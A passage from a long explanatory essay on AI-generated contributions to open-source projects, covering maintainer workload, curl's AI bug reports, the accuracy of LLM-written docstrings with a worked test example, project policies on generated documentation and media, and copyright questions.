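Open-source projects can't simply copy this company's approach. A company can require its staff to review changes, and a colleague who wrote a bad change will still be there next week to fix it. This company also bought AI tools without limits on their use, and most of the gain came in newer repositories. A volunteer project that triples its incoming pull requests can't order anyone to review them, and some contributors will have moved on to another project by the time somebody finds a fault. The flat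 revert rate is therefore encouraging for company teams like these, but the doubled load is probably more relevant to maintainers.

### A maintainer who welcomes the patches

Miguel de Icaza has had a much better experience. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, now involve AI. Early AI-written fixes, which he mostly found by browsing other people's copies of the project, covered up symptoms and were not worth merging. Over the past year, AI-written fixes have gone from plainly wrong to "in the right ballpark".

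Many of these pull requests still need work, and de Icaza has AI tools review them before he reads them closely. For decades, maintainers answered requests with "patches welcome", knowing that most users would never send one, but now users do. De Icaza values each pull request partly as proof that somebody hit a real problem and cared enough to work on it, which is a better guide to what needs fixing than a maintainer's own wish list.

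If every submission, good or bad, gives the maintainer information worth 20 minutes of work, it takes up a net 25 minutes instead of 45. For a maintainer who could write the patch in an hour, the break-even threshold drops from 75% to about 42%.

Whether a maintainer learns anything from a submission depends on who sends it. SwiftTerm is a library, so its contributors are probably programmers who came across the bug while working on their own software. An account that sends pull requests to 20 repositories in a month has not run into a problem in all of them. De Icaza harshly criticizes people who paste an LLM's confident explanations at maintainers without understanding the code, but he seems to meet them only occasionally. One person with decades of experience decides what SwiftTerm accepts, and de Icaza acknowledges that a large project with a few overstretched reviewers is in a different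 position.

### curl: better reports, more work

Daniel Stenberg founded and still leads curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data. Most of his writing about AI concerns security reports, which point to possible vulnerabilities in existing code and rarely include a fix. These reports are poor evidence about the quality of contributed code, but they show how a team's workload can change when submissions improve.

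In 2025, many of the reports described bugs that did not exist. Stenberg wrote that each report took three or four members of the security team half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

By spring, the invented bugs had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15–16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI, but reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By May, more than one arrived each day, and handling them took almost all of Stenberg's working time. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. In slides for a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg notes that better reports take longer to process, and some take days. That makes sense, since the team can't dismiss a credible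 report until somebody has understood it.

A batch from Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, shows how accurate AI bug reports have become. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that arrived in one email on 5 November. The curl team confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 described something real. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. As with most bugs that AI finds, no user had ever run into these problems. Stenberg was glad to have the flaws reported, but thought curl should reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

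AI-assisted code came to curl later. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reports a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over the previous month or so. The quality was uneven, and many contributors sent long generated explanations, perhaps because they didn't understand their own changes. The project responded by limiting every contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

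A month later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, was more positive, noting that curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and that many of the newcomers clearly had help from AI tools. Stenberg was spending more time than usual reviewing and commenting, but thought this was a good thing if it enlarged the team. In an update on 5 December 2026, Stenberg credits AI with giving many of these people the help and confidence they needed. Some of them have stayed. By late November, only fourteen people had ten or more commits merged in 2026, and five of those were newcomers.

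## Is documentation a safer use than code?

Documentation might seem safer than code for newcomers like these to write with an LLM. A wrong sentence in a manual does not crash the program, and a maintainer can correct it without touching anything else. Many projects also have so little documentation that their maintainers can't be selective about contributions. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, sampled 238 functions from 12 Python projects and found that only 47% had a docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function. Some docstrings are also uninformative. In html2text, a program that converts web pages to text, "Soft breaks" is the whole docstring of a function that changes how later line breaks appear in the output.

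Projects also seem willing to accept documentation from agents. In the five-agent comparison, Rahman and colleagues found that projects merged 92% of Codex's documentation pull requests, 75% of Claude Code's, 74% of Cursor's, 71% of Devin's and 61% of Copilot's. Each agent's merge rate was 11 to 23 percentage points higher for documentation than for new features.

### What the merge rates leave out

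Because so many Codex users merge their own pull requests, the 92% may be a poor measure of what other people thought of the text. People left about one comment for every 50 of Codex's documentation pull requests. Copilot and Devin, by contrast, can't merge their own work. Copilot's documentation drew 1.85 human comments per pull request, more than any other kind of Copilot task, and Devin's drew three times as many as its bug fixes. Reviewers who had to look at generated documentation evidently found plenty to discuss.

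It is also unclear how much of this work was documentation. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) found that 29.0% of 1,478 documentation pull requests by agents, and 16.6% of 519 by people, changed no documentation files. Some of these were probably mislabelled code changes. But the researchers identified documentation by file names and folders, so a pull request that only rewrote docstrings inside Python files would also count as changing none.

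Yamasaki and colleagues then found 119 files where a person's commit came straight after an agent's. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing. This could mean that the text was good, or that the person was changing something else and never read it. The study has no comparable figure for documentation that people wrote.

False documentation can cause harm later, when a person or a coding agent relies on it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that outdated comments and inconsistent docstrings can steer the code, reviews and tests that LLMs produce. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) describes an experiment in which comments that came from the buggy version of the code gave repair models no useful guidance and sometimes misled them, because the comments described the bug as if it were intended. Similarly, an LLM documenting the photo viewer's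 faulty delete function might write that deleted pictures cannot be recovered, which would be accurate but would present the bug as intended behavior.

### Why false statements get past readers

Prose has no test suite, so readers have to catch the errors, and people seem to be bad at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers ten functions each. Each function came with an LLM-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result, and the programmers had to say whether it was right.

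They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. One function in the study returns the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion for it looks reasonable, but for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it expects [1, 1] instead of [1].

Most of the assertions came with a plain-English explanation, but overall the explanations did not help. Poor explanations lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones, and people were more confident with a poor explanation than with none (4.25 against 3.99).

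Assertions are denser than ordinary documentation, so people may do better with prose. Half of the assertions were also deliberately wrong, probably a higher share than in a typical manual. But the result for poor explanations is a bad sign for documentation, since those explanations were fluent text about code. When ten more programmers thought aloud while doing the task, they often compared an assertion with the function's written description, which can miss errors about the code that appear in both.

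### How accurate are unedited drafts?

Eghbali and colleagues devised a strict test of whether a docstring is complete. They delete the function's body, give an LLM the docstring and the rest of the file, and ask it to write the function again. If the new function gets the same test results as the original, the docstring contained enough information.

With a single prompt, 34.0% of generated docstrings passed. The researchers' tool, which repeats the process, compares the rebuilt function with the original, and adds missing details to the docstring, raised the share to 53.4%. Both figures come from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025, and current models would presumably do much better. A docstring can also fail because the model that rebuilds the function makes a mistake.

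A docstring can pass the test and still contain a false statement. One that the researchers present as a success describes code from the OpenHands project that reads a list of websites allowed to connect from a browser. According to the docstring, if nobody has set the list, it "defaults to an empty tuple, allowing all origins". The default is an empty tuple, but nothing in the function supports the claim that this allows all origins, and an empty list of permitted sites would normally permit none. The project's test checks only whether the list is empty, so it can't detect the error. An administrator who believed the docstring could waste hours as a result.

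Other studies give similar warnings. *Context Matters* (2026) lists wrong parameter meanings, side effects and exceptions among the plausible mistakes in generated docstrings, and recommends treating the docstrings as drafts. Its generated summaries were about six times as long as the originals, which also gives reviewers more to check. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), models answered 15 questions about code, and on average more than half of their answers contained something invented. These were older models answering questions rather than writing manuals, but the task is similar.

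Few researchers have asked people to judge longer LLM-written documents. Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, had eight models document a medical physics library and four LLMs score the pages from 1 to 5. GPT-5 nano got 4.50 for clarity but 3.16 for faithfulness to the code. No person checked those scores, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy. *The Illusion of Agentic Complexity in README.md Generation* (2026) scores README files, the introductory pages of projects, by their similarity to the existing text and with an LLM judge. A README can score well on similarity even if it contains an installation command that fails.

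### Do people find it useful?

Eghbali and colleagues asked 11 people, who had about three years of Python experience on average, to understand and then change functions in well-known Python projects. Each person did three tasks with the original docstring and three with one from the researchers' tool. Participants rated the generated docstrings as more helpful for understanding the code (3.76 out of 5, against 2.58) and for changing it (2.85 against 2.15). The tasks took 6.48 minutes on average either way, so the generated docstrings saved no measurable time, at least in a study this small.

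*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) offers a possible reason, though its experiments measured an LLM's performance, not people's. Descriptions helped the model when they stated rules that the code did not enforce. Restating readable code added nothing, even for a source file of 423 lines. This is a problem for generated documentation, because an LLM that sees only the code is best placed to restate it. Rules that the code does not show have to come from a person or from a written record such as an old discussion.

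All of this concerns unedited text. The closest evidence on edited text comes from *Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026). Six practitioners answered users' questions about software, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an LLM tool that drafted the answer, checked it against a style guideline and suggested revisions. The practitioners controlled the content throughout. They were 24.4% faster with the tool, though that difference could be due to chance, and 17 users were clearly more satisfied with the tool-supported answers.

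Users can be satisfied with documentation that misinforms them. Obaidi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kabir and colleagues, in which LLMs' answers to programming questions often contained errors, but readers sometimes preferred them because they were well written. No study yet seems to have counted the errors left in project documentation after a contributor has checked and edited an LLM's draft.

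### Translations and keeping pages up to date

Translation looks like a good use for LLMs, because the facts are already in the original. *Bridging Language Gaps in Open-Source Documentation with Large-Language-Model Translation* (Adejumo, Johnson and Guizani, 2025) had two models from 2024 translate 50 README files into German, with instructions to leave code, links and formatting alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.5 out of 100 for preserving code and 93.7 for links, while GPT-4o scored 85.2 and 89.5. Longer files came out worse. A script can find and repair damage to code and links, but it can't measure the quality of the German, and no German speaker rated the translations.

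Adejumo and colleagues also tracked 20 translations after large projects had merged them, regardless of who made them. Over the next six months, the English README received a median of 8.5 commits and its translation a median of zero. An LLM could translate every update within seconds, and Mozilla set up roughly this for its support site in October 2025.

The volunteers who translate that site discussed the results in *Community call*, a forum thread that kelimutu (2025) started. An Italian volunteer found the bot's translations of new articles quite accurate, but its updates overwrote things people had added, such as a link explaining the word "tenant" to less experienced readers. The volunteer had spent a long time training two new translators, who lost interest once the bot began to handle each article seconds after it changed. The Japanese team disbanded. According to Linuxiac's *AI Controversy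 Forces End of Mozilla’s Japanese SUMO Community*, the team's leader complained that the bot ignored the team's guidelines and replaced approved translations. The site offered volunteers a week to review each translation, which is a form of human review, but several wanted to make the first attempt themselves and not just correct the bot's.

Documentation in the original language also goes out of date. Watanabe and colleagues describe a pull request in which Claude Code changed the code but left an obsolete section in the installation instructions, which somebody had to remove. LLMs can detect outdated documentation, with mixed success. The results in *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) include 10,702 cases where an update was due. Working as an agent, Gemma 3 27B detected 69% of them, and 11% of its alarms were false. Qwen 3 32B with a simple prompt detected 77%, but about a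 third of its alarms were false. These alarms could help maintainers who know that the models miss about a quarter of outdated pages.

### Checking a description claim by claim

Reading a generated description from top to bottom invites the reader to nod along. It is safer to split it into separate claims and look for each one in the code. Suppose the photo viewer has a function that exports pictures, and an LLM has written its docstring:

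```python
def export(photo, path, quality=85, overwrite=False):
    """Save a copy of the photo as a JPEG file.

    quality: from 1 to 100, 90 by default.
    overwrite: whether to replace an existing file, False by default.

    Raises FileExistsError if the file exists and overwrite is False.
    A failed export never changes an existing file.
    """
    if os.path.exists(path) and not overwrite:
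        raise FileExistsError(path)
    with open(path, "wb") as file:
        file.write(encode_jpeg(photo, quality))
```

The docstring makes six claims:

| Claim | What the code shows | How a tool could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The function saves a JPEG file | True, if `encode_jpeg` does what its name suggests | Export a picture and inspect the file |
| The default quality is 90 | False, it is 85 | Compare with the function's first line |
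| Quality runs from 1 to 100 | Not visible here, so the reviewer has to open `encode_jpeg` | Try values at and beyond both ends |
| `overwrite` is False by default | True | Compare with the function's first line |
| An existing file causes `FileExistsError` | True when `overwrite` is False | Run a short test |
| A failed export never changes an existing file | False when `overwrite` is True | Run a test, once somebody has thought of it |

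Anyone who checks will easily find the wrong default. The invented guarantee is harder to find because it is true in the case the docstring has just described, where `overwrite` is False and the function stops before it touches the file. When `overwrite` is True, `open(path, "wb")` empties the old file before `encode_jpeg` has produced anything, so if the encoding then fails, the user loses the old picture and has no new one.

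A reviewer who isn't sure can turn the sentence into a test:

```python
def test_failed_export_keeps_old_file(tmp_path):
    old = tmp_path / "beach.jpg"
    old.write_bytes(b"old picture")
    with patch("viewer.encode_jpeg", side_effect=ValueError):
        with pytest.raises(ValueError):
            export(None, old, overwrite=True)
    assert old.read_bytes() == b"old picture"
```

The test deliberately makes the encoding fail, then reads the old file. The file is empty, so the test fails. The contributor can delete the sentence or improve the function. Encoding the picture before opening the file would make the test pass, but a full disk could still ruin the old file halfway through writing, so "never" would still be too strong.

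Projects can automate much of this checking. A script can follow every link and compare documented parameter names and defaults with the code, and Python's `doctest` module runs the examples in docstrings and compares their output with the output shown there. LLMs can do some of the rest. The system in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) drafts documentation from forum posts, has the model check each piece of information against its source post, and discards what fails. This should remove some fabricated information, but not errors in the posts themselves.

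No tool can tell from this code why the default is 85. The real reason may be that a website popular with the viewer's users rejects larger files, but an LLM might give the plausible explanation that 85 balances file size and quality. A tool also can't decide whether the docstring should warn people not to export over their originals, which would lose detail to JPEG compression. If the contributor doesn't know such things, the honest options are to ask a maintainer or leave them out.

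Checking the claims in a draft also doesn't reveal what is missing. This docstring omits whether the exported copy keeps the date and location stored in the original, which someone about to publish a photo of their home would want to know. As with code, it helps to list what is needed before reading the draft.

### Projects that are stricter about prose than code

If documentation were clearly a safer use than code, projects would tend to restrict it less. PROJ, for example, is still undecided about LLM-written code, but its policy approves generated documentation if the contributor edits it and reviews it for correctness and relevance. PROJ took most of its policy from LLVM's, so these rules may not reflect much debate within PROJ itself.

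Several other projects do the opposite. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that maintains some open-source software, accepts LLM-assisted code but requires people to write the comments and documentation. The EFF gives no separate reason for this in its announcement, but it does require contributors to understand their code. A comment is some evidence of that understanding only if the contributor wrote it.

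Bevy tolerates careful use of AI for code but bans AI-written prose from its documentation, issues, pull request descriptions and release notes. Rust's *LLM Usage Policy* allows some LLM-created code under experimental rules, but no LLM-created documentation. The ban includes substantial source code comments and the compiler's error messages. Contributors may use an LLM for trivial changes, such as fixing a typo or a link, if they disclose it. The policy applies only to Rust's main repository and the teams that agreed to it, and it does not cover the language's own documentation.

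Not every project treats documentation and code differently. NLnet Labs' *LLM Policy* requires humans to write both. The Carpentries teaches programming, and written lessons are much of what it produces. Its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* accepts generated text if the contributor has picked out the relevant parts and checked that they are true.

### Can editing remove the effect of the origin?

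Rust and PROJ disagree about edited text. Under Rust's policy, documentation counts as LLM-created even if a person has since edited it, because "No amount of editing can change how it was originally created". Rust adds that the origin sets the style, which is very hard to change afterwards.

The quoted sentence is true but does little to justify the ban. Editing can't change where a paragraph came from, but a user looking up the default quality doesn't care about that if the number is right. The ban therefore depends on the claim about style, for which Rust cites no measurements. In the two small studies with human ratings, people preferred the generated docstrings and the LLM-supported answers. But those raters weren't Rust reviewers, and somebody who reads generated prose every day may tire of it in a way that a one-off study wouldn't show.

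Rust also tells people in the project not to investigate whether others used an LLM. Its policy warns that style is not evidence of LLM use, and that people who speak English as a second language are among those most likely to be accused. Bevy, which once banned all AI-generated contributions, found that it could sometimes detect generated prose but could rarely prove that it was generated. If readers often can't tell where a text came from, its style can't be harming them much in those cases.

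Editing probably changes a draft's style more than its choice of contents. Someone editing the export docstring will correct 90 to 85, may miss the false guarantee, and may well never think of the missing warning. Kaufman and Murali's evidence suggests that a contributor who only reads the draft could miss many of its errors and feel sure that it is fine. This is a better argument for Rust's rule than the one about style, and it means that PROJ's "reviews" has to include checking the draft against the code.

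Human authorship doesn't guarantee good documentation either, since people leave things out and often write nothing at all. Eghbali and colleagues had an LLM predict what functions would return using only their documentation. It got 58% right with the projects' original docstrings and 70% with docstrings generated from a single prompt.

PROJ's rule looks sufficient for lists of parameters, defaults and exceptions, where scripts and tests can check nearly everything, and refusing a checked draft may just mean having no documentation. But for explanations of why something works as it does, and warnings about how not to use it, the content has to come from a person anyway. Rust lets contributors question an LLM privately about the code and then write the text themselves. This takes perhaps half an hour for a page, and they find out which parts they can't yet explain.

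## Why do some projects that accept generated code refuse generated images and audio?

Several projects that tolerate generated code refuse all generated images and audio. A contributor can check a generated docstring against the code it describes, but can't check a picture or sound effect this way because it doesn't describe anything. Some of the projects' reasons concern the quality of the work, and others concern the law or fairness to artists. Most of these reasons also apply to code, though often less strongly.

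### Blender's proposal

The first version of the *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* for Blender, the open-source 3D program, would have let people use AI for code and text but not for images or 3D assets. The developer who drafted it had adapted the policy of Fedora, a Linux distribution. They left art out because they thought it made more sense to use art created with Blender and other open-source tools, and because copyright concerns seemed harder to verify for art than for code.

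The first reason mostly concerns Blender's purpose. Illustrating the project's blog with generated images would advertise a way to make pictures without Blender. But the same objection applies to pictures painted in Photoshop, and the proposal doesn't exclude those.

The second version has no rule about images. It covers code, documentation, designs, bug reports and comments, so generated artwork seems to be neither allowed nor banned. It applies the copyright concern to code as well, and reviewers may reject generated code that doesn't clearly extend or restructure Blender's existing code.

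The discussion had 96 replies by 9 May 2026, according to Blender's forum index. On 1 May, Blender Foundation chair Siddi (2026) had written in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies* that the project urgently needed to define its position on generative AI in software development and documentation. The foundation had just faced complaints for accepting Anthropic as a member of its development fund, and had decided to take the money as a single donation instead. Blender's refusal of generated art was a draft rule that its author later removed, so it is weak evidence of what the project as a whole wants.

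Blender's *Guidelines for AI-enabled features* state that the project has no plans to add features that generate artwork or meshes from prompts, and that any AI model used in the program should be built on lawfully licensed content. The contribution proposal sets no such condition for the models that people use to write Blender's code.

### Rules elsewhere

Bevy accepts some generated code but no generated media, and says it is particularly troubled by AI's effect on artists. It suggests that contributors use a permissively licensed asset, make one by hand or commission an artist.

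GameMaker, a commercial game engine whose source people can read and modify under the vendor's terms, announced similar rules on 1 December 2026. According to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026), it refuses generated documentation, images and audio, and asks for real screenshots. It also refuses substantial generated code, so its rules for code are not much looser. GameMaker says it needs the rules to keep the core code stable and the maintenance manageable. Those are reasons to be careful with code, but a generated sound effect is unlikely to threaten the engine's stability or make it much harder to maintain.

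The rules at Godot and GameMaker apply only to contributions to the engines, so developers may still use generated art in their own games. An engine also needs far fewer images and sounds than a game does, so it loses little by refusing generated ones.

Asset libraries, which collect art for other people's projects, have more at stake. BlenderKit's *No AI Assets* explains that the library consists of artists' work and that BlenderKit is siding with those artists for now. OpenGameArt, a library of free game art, has paused generated submissions until pending court cases are decided. Ragnar Random (2025) stresses in *A clarification on the use of Ai generated "art"* that the pause is about whether people can safely use the files, and that OpenGameArt has taken no position on generated art itself.

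Ragnar Random, who was hosting a game jam (an event where people make small games to a set of rules), let entrants use generated assets if they followed the generator's terms, disclosed the use of AI and credited the model along with any available licence. Entrants also had to use at least six OpenGameArt assets.

Poly Haven, another asset library, uses some AI tools, including one that helps turn photographs of surfaces into textures that repeat without a visible seam. It won't rely on generators to produce assets in bulk, though it expects their output eventually to match or exceed its own. It also thinks that an artist who needs a fire extinguisher for a scene probably doesn't care whether somebody modelled, scanned or generated it.

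WordPress, the website software, treats media much like code. Its *AI Guidelines*, which WordPress (2026) announced in February, cover images and screenshots as well as code and don't ban AI tools. They ask contributors to review the output, disclose any meaningful use of AI and make sure that the project can license the result under the GPL, which lets people share and change a program if they pass on the same rights.

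### Reviewing a function and a sound effect

Suppose somebody contributes two generated items to the photo viewer. One is a function that picks an unused file name when an exported picture would overwrite another, turning `beach.jpg` into `beach (2).jpg`. The other is a half-second chime that plays when the export finishes.

| Step | The function | The chime |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The issue states which name the viewer should choose | The issue asks for something "short and friendly" |
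| Behaviour | Run it on a folder that contains `beach.jpg` | Listen to it |
| Edge cases | Names with no extension, or a folder that already has `beach (2).jpg` | Cheap speakers, headphones, 50 exports in a row |
| Fit | Search the project for other code that picks names | Play it next to the viewer's other sounds |
| Automated test | Can show that the name is wrong | Can show that the file is faulty |
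| Editing | Change one line and run the tests again | Trim or fade it, or generate a new one |
| Origin | Compare with the project's code and search for unusual lines | Search for matching recordings |

Software can test a sound file for some things. This test uses Python's standard library and assumes that the file stores each sample as a 16-bit number:

```python
def test_chime_is_short_and_undistorted():
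    with wave.open("sounds/export_done.wav") as sound:
        length = sound.getnframes() / sound.getframerate()
        samples = array("h", sound.readframes(sound.getnframes()))
    assert length < 1.0   # seconds
    assert max(abs(s) for s in samples) < 32767
```

The largest value a 16-bit sample can hold is 32,767, and a recording that reaches it is often distorted. The test catches a file that is too long or too loud, but it doesn't check what the sound is, so it would pass a half-second recording of a dog barking.

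Code can be tested objectively in ways that images and audio can't, but this is a poor reason to refuse generated sounds in particular, because a chime recorded on a real glockenspiel can't be tested that way either. Projects rely on somebody's judgement to accept human-made art, and they judge much of their code the same way, since no test shows whether a function is readable or suits the design.

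The chime is in one respect easier to review than the name-picking function, because the maintainer hears all of it in half a second and it has no branch that runs only when the folder is full. A bad chime is annoying from the first day, but a bug in the function could go unnoticed for a year and then overwrite somebody's picture. If projects cared only about the harm from undetected faults, they would have more reason to restrict generated code than generated sound effects.

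### Style and editable files

Consistency of style is a better argument for refusing generated assets that belong to a set than for refusing a single one. If a photo viewer has 40 icons drawn with the same line width and somebody generates the 41st, it may have slightly thicker lines or a shadow falling the other way. The maintainer can see this at a glance and reject the icon. Volunteers' drawings can clash in the same way, so this is an argument for a style guide rather than a ban on generated art. The argument may also weaken as generators produce better output, which Poly Haven expects.

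Generated images and audio lack editable source files, which causes trouble when someone wants to change them later. Code is its own source, so anyone who wants a program to name a file `beach-2.jpg` instead of `beach (2).jpg` can change the line that adds the brackets. An artist edits a picture in a file with separate layers, a 3D model in its original scene and a piece of music in a project with a track for each instrument, then exports the flat file that the program uses.

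An image generator typically produces only a flat image. If a photo viewer adds a dark theme, someone who has the original drawing of an icon can change its background and leave the rest alone. A contributor who has only a generated bitmap must cut the picture apart by hand or generate another one, which may not match the first. Keeping the prompt helps only if the same version of the model is still available, and even then a small change to the prompt can alter the whole picture.

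For GPL projects, the lack of an editable source file also raises a legal question, because the licence defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes. For a generated bitmap, that form may be the bitmap itself. But human artists also often submit only the exported file, and a project that objects to this can require layered files from everyone. This rule would exclude most generated pictures without anyone having to prove that they were generated, though it would allow an icon that an LLM wrote as SVG text, which is fully editable.

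### Can people recognise generated media?

One participant in Blender's discussion defended the different treatment on practical grounds, arguing that AI art is generally "blatantly obvious" while a capable programmer's code looks the same with or without AI. A contributor to the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase* offers a reason: a programming language restricts what one can write, so code carries relatively little information compared with images or audio. Two people who write the file-name function may well produce nearly the same ten lines, but they would not paint the same 512 by 512 picture, because each of its 262,144 pixels could differ.

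A generated picture can contain more traces of its origin than generated code can, but people still have to notice them. In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to sort 50 pictures into human art and AI art. About 11,000 people took part, and the median participant got 60% right, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious flaws, which made the test harder than sorting a generator's unfiltered output, but a contributor who wants to hide the use of AI would choose pictures the same way.

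People also have trouble recognizing generated music. The streaming company Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos reported in November 2025 that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries couldn't tell fully generated music from human-made music in a listening test. Deezer develops software that detects generated music, so it benefits from the finding. A short sound such as a chime gives listeners even fewer clues than a song.

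Bevy could not reliably enforce its earlier ban on all AI contributions, and a ban on generated media is likely to have the same problem. It may still be easier to enforce for art, because a game engine project receives few images and its maintainers can ask the artist for sketches or layered files.

The forbidden tools are also hard to define. In Blender's discussion, a developer pointed out that editors have been able to write a function's declaration automatically for decades, and that an AI tool can produce exactly the same text. Graphics software poses a similar problem. Blender has long included AI denoisers, which remove the speckles from a rendered image, and an artist in the same discussion said that people who oppose generative AI usually don't mind them. Bevy's rule presumably allows a denoised render, but it forbids a hand-painted texture with one generated patch.

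### Does the label change how people rate the work?

In *Humans versus AI*, a 2023 experiment by Bellaiche and colleagues, people rated AI-generated paintings on liking, beauty, profundity and worth. The researchers randomly labelled each painting as made by a human or by AI. People rated the same paintings higher on all four measures when they were labelled as human-made.

With music, the effect depends on the genre. In *AI Composer Bias*, also from 2023, Shank and colleagues told listeners that either a person or an AI had composed the pieces they heard. Listeners liked classical excerpts less when they believed an AI had composed them, but this belief made no difference for electronic music. The researchers suggest that electronic music already sounds like something a machine might make. If so, an AI label may do little harm to a short interface sound but more to a score for strings.

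People can like generated pictures when they don't know the origin. The two best-liked pictures in Alexander's test were AI-made, both among all participants and among those who disliked AI art the most. Together, these results don't support refusing generated images on the grounds that they look worse, but they suggest that people value a picture less once they learn it was generated. That is a practical reason for a project to refuse generated art if its users would object.

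The role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* illustrates the risk. In December 2025, the Indie Game Awards, which had a rule against generative AI, took back two awards, including Game of the Year, because the game had come out with some generated placeholder textures. The developer had replaced them within days of release. The decision shows how the organisers enforced their rule, but it is little evidence of how players felt. The game had sold millions of copies, and that same month it won the top prize at the larger Game Awards.

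Most users never learn who wrote a bug fix, but some also care whether code was generated. The artist in Blender's discussion posts work in communities hostile to generative AI and always states that none was used to make it. An artist who could no longer say so would largely have to stop using Blender. Another participant replied that how programmers wrote Blender's code doesn't affect how someone makes a picture with it. The artist agreed that a ban on generated code would be impractical but still wanted Blender to state officially that such code was unwelcome.

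### Harm to artists

BlenderKit's reason is that companies trained image generators on artists' work, mostly without asking or paying them, and that people now use those generators for jobs that artists might otherwise have had. This reason would still hold if generated art were flawless and entirely legal.

The second part, about artists' pay, is weaker for a volunteer project than for a game studio. If the photo viewer project needs a chime and has no money, the alternative to generating one is probably a free recording from a library, so the ban wouldn't protect any artist's fee. The argument is stronger when a project has a budget and would follow Bevy's suggestion to commission an artist.

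The first part doesn't depend on money. A project may reasonably decline to use a product it thinks was made unfairly, especially when artists are its users or contributors, as at Blender and BlenderKit. Legal permission wouldn't necessarily settle this either. One participant in the discussion of Blender's guidelines for AI features had published a lot of work under Creative Commons licences, which permit many kinds of reuse in advance. The participant wrote that training on that work may well count as lawful but would still feel like a violation.

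Programmers can make the same complaint about generated code. A user of the game engine Panda3D, in *Setting in Place a GenAI Policy*, calls it plagiarised and says it makes a mockery of the licences of developers whose code was used for training. A Blender user in *From Blender MCP to 3D-Agent... Anthropic partners with Blender* calls for a single ban on generated code, artwork, 3D models and everything else, in solidarity with artists, writers and programmers.

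Programmers who accept generated code into a project are accepting a risk to their own trade, but accepting generated art puts the trade of artists at risk, and artists often have little say in how a code repository is run. This is a decent reason for programmers to be more cautious about art, though it doesn't address the objections of programmers who oppose generated code.

### Who owns generated work?

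Copyright gives the author of a work control over copying, and an open-source licence gives part of that control away on conditions. If nobody owns the copyright in a picture or a function, there is nothing to license. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that writing a prompt does not, on its own, give a person enough control over the result to make them its author.

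One of its examples is a generated picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The long prompt specified all of these details but left the cat's breed and pose to the system, which also added a human hand to hold the newspaper. A person can still own what they visibly contributed, such as a drawing they fed into the generator, creative changes to the output, or the way they arranged several outputs.

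In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that US copyright requires a human author. Thaler had listed a machine as the picture's only author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human help is enough for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Other countries may decide differently. In 2023, a Beijing court recognised a person's copyright in a picture they had generated with prompts and settings.

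The American copyright rule is the same for code as for art. The human review that projects require, such as reading and testing a function, can show that the code works, but it doesn't add any of the contributor's own expression. A draft that the contributor checks and leaves unchanged may therefore have no copyright at all. Editing can create copyright, but only in the parts that the person creatively changed.

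A Godot maintainer warns in an earlier post in *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase* against "poisoning" the engine with code that turns out not to be copyrightable. The danger seems modest for code. If the photo viewer has 40,000 lines under the GPL and 30 of them have no owner, anyone in the United States could copy those 30 lines into a closed program without following the licence. But somebody who copied the whole viewer would still be copying 39,970 lines that belong to people.

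The loss of copyright protection can be larger for art, because a picture or a piece of music is usually complete in itself. If an asset library offers a pack of 200 generated game characters and requires users to credit the maker and share their changes, those terms may cover little more than the selection and arrangement of the pack. People could then use any single character without following the terms. This matters to a library that wants to enforce its terms, but a project that needs one chime can use it whether or not anybody owns the copyright.

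### Does it copy somebody else's work?

Infringing somebody else's copyright is more serious than having no copyright of your own, and the law on infringement treats much code differently from art. Copyright protects the way somebody expressed an idea, not the idea itself. When there are only a few sensible ways to write a function, US courts give the wording little or no protection. A picture or a melody is mostly expression, so a close copy is much more likely to infringe.

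The risk of copied code can vary within one patch. In the AI-drafted patch that added support for 16-bit floating-point numbers to Blender, 200 lines were routine, and anyone could compare them with the existing code they imitated. The other 20 converted 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones and handled infinities, not-a-number (NaN) values, and values too small for the usual format. Programmers have published many versions of this conversion, and the model could have reproduced any of them.

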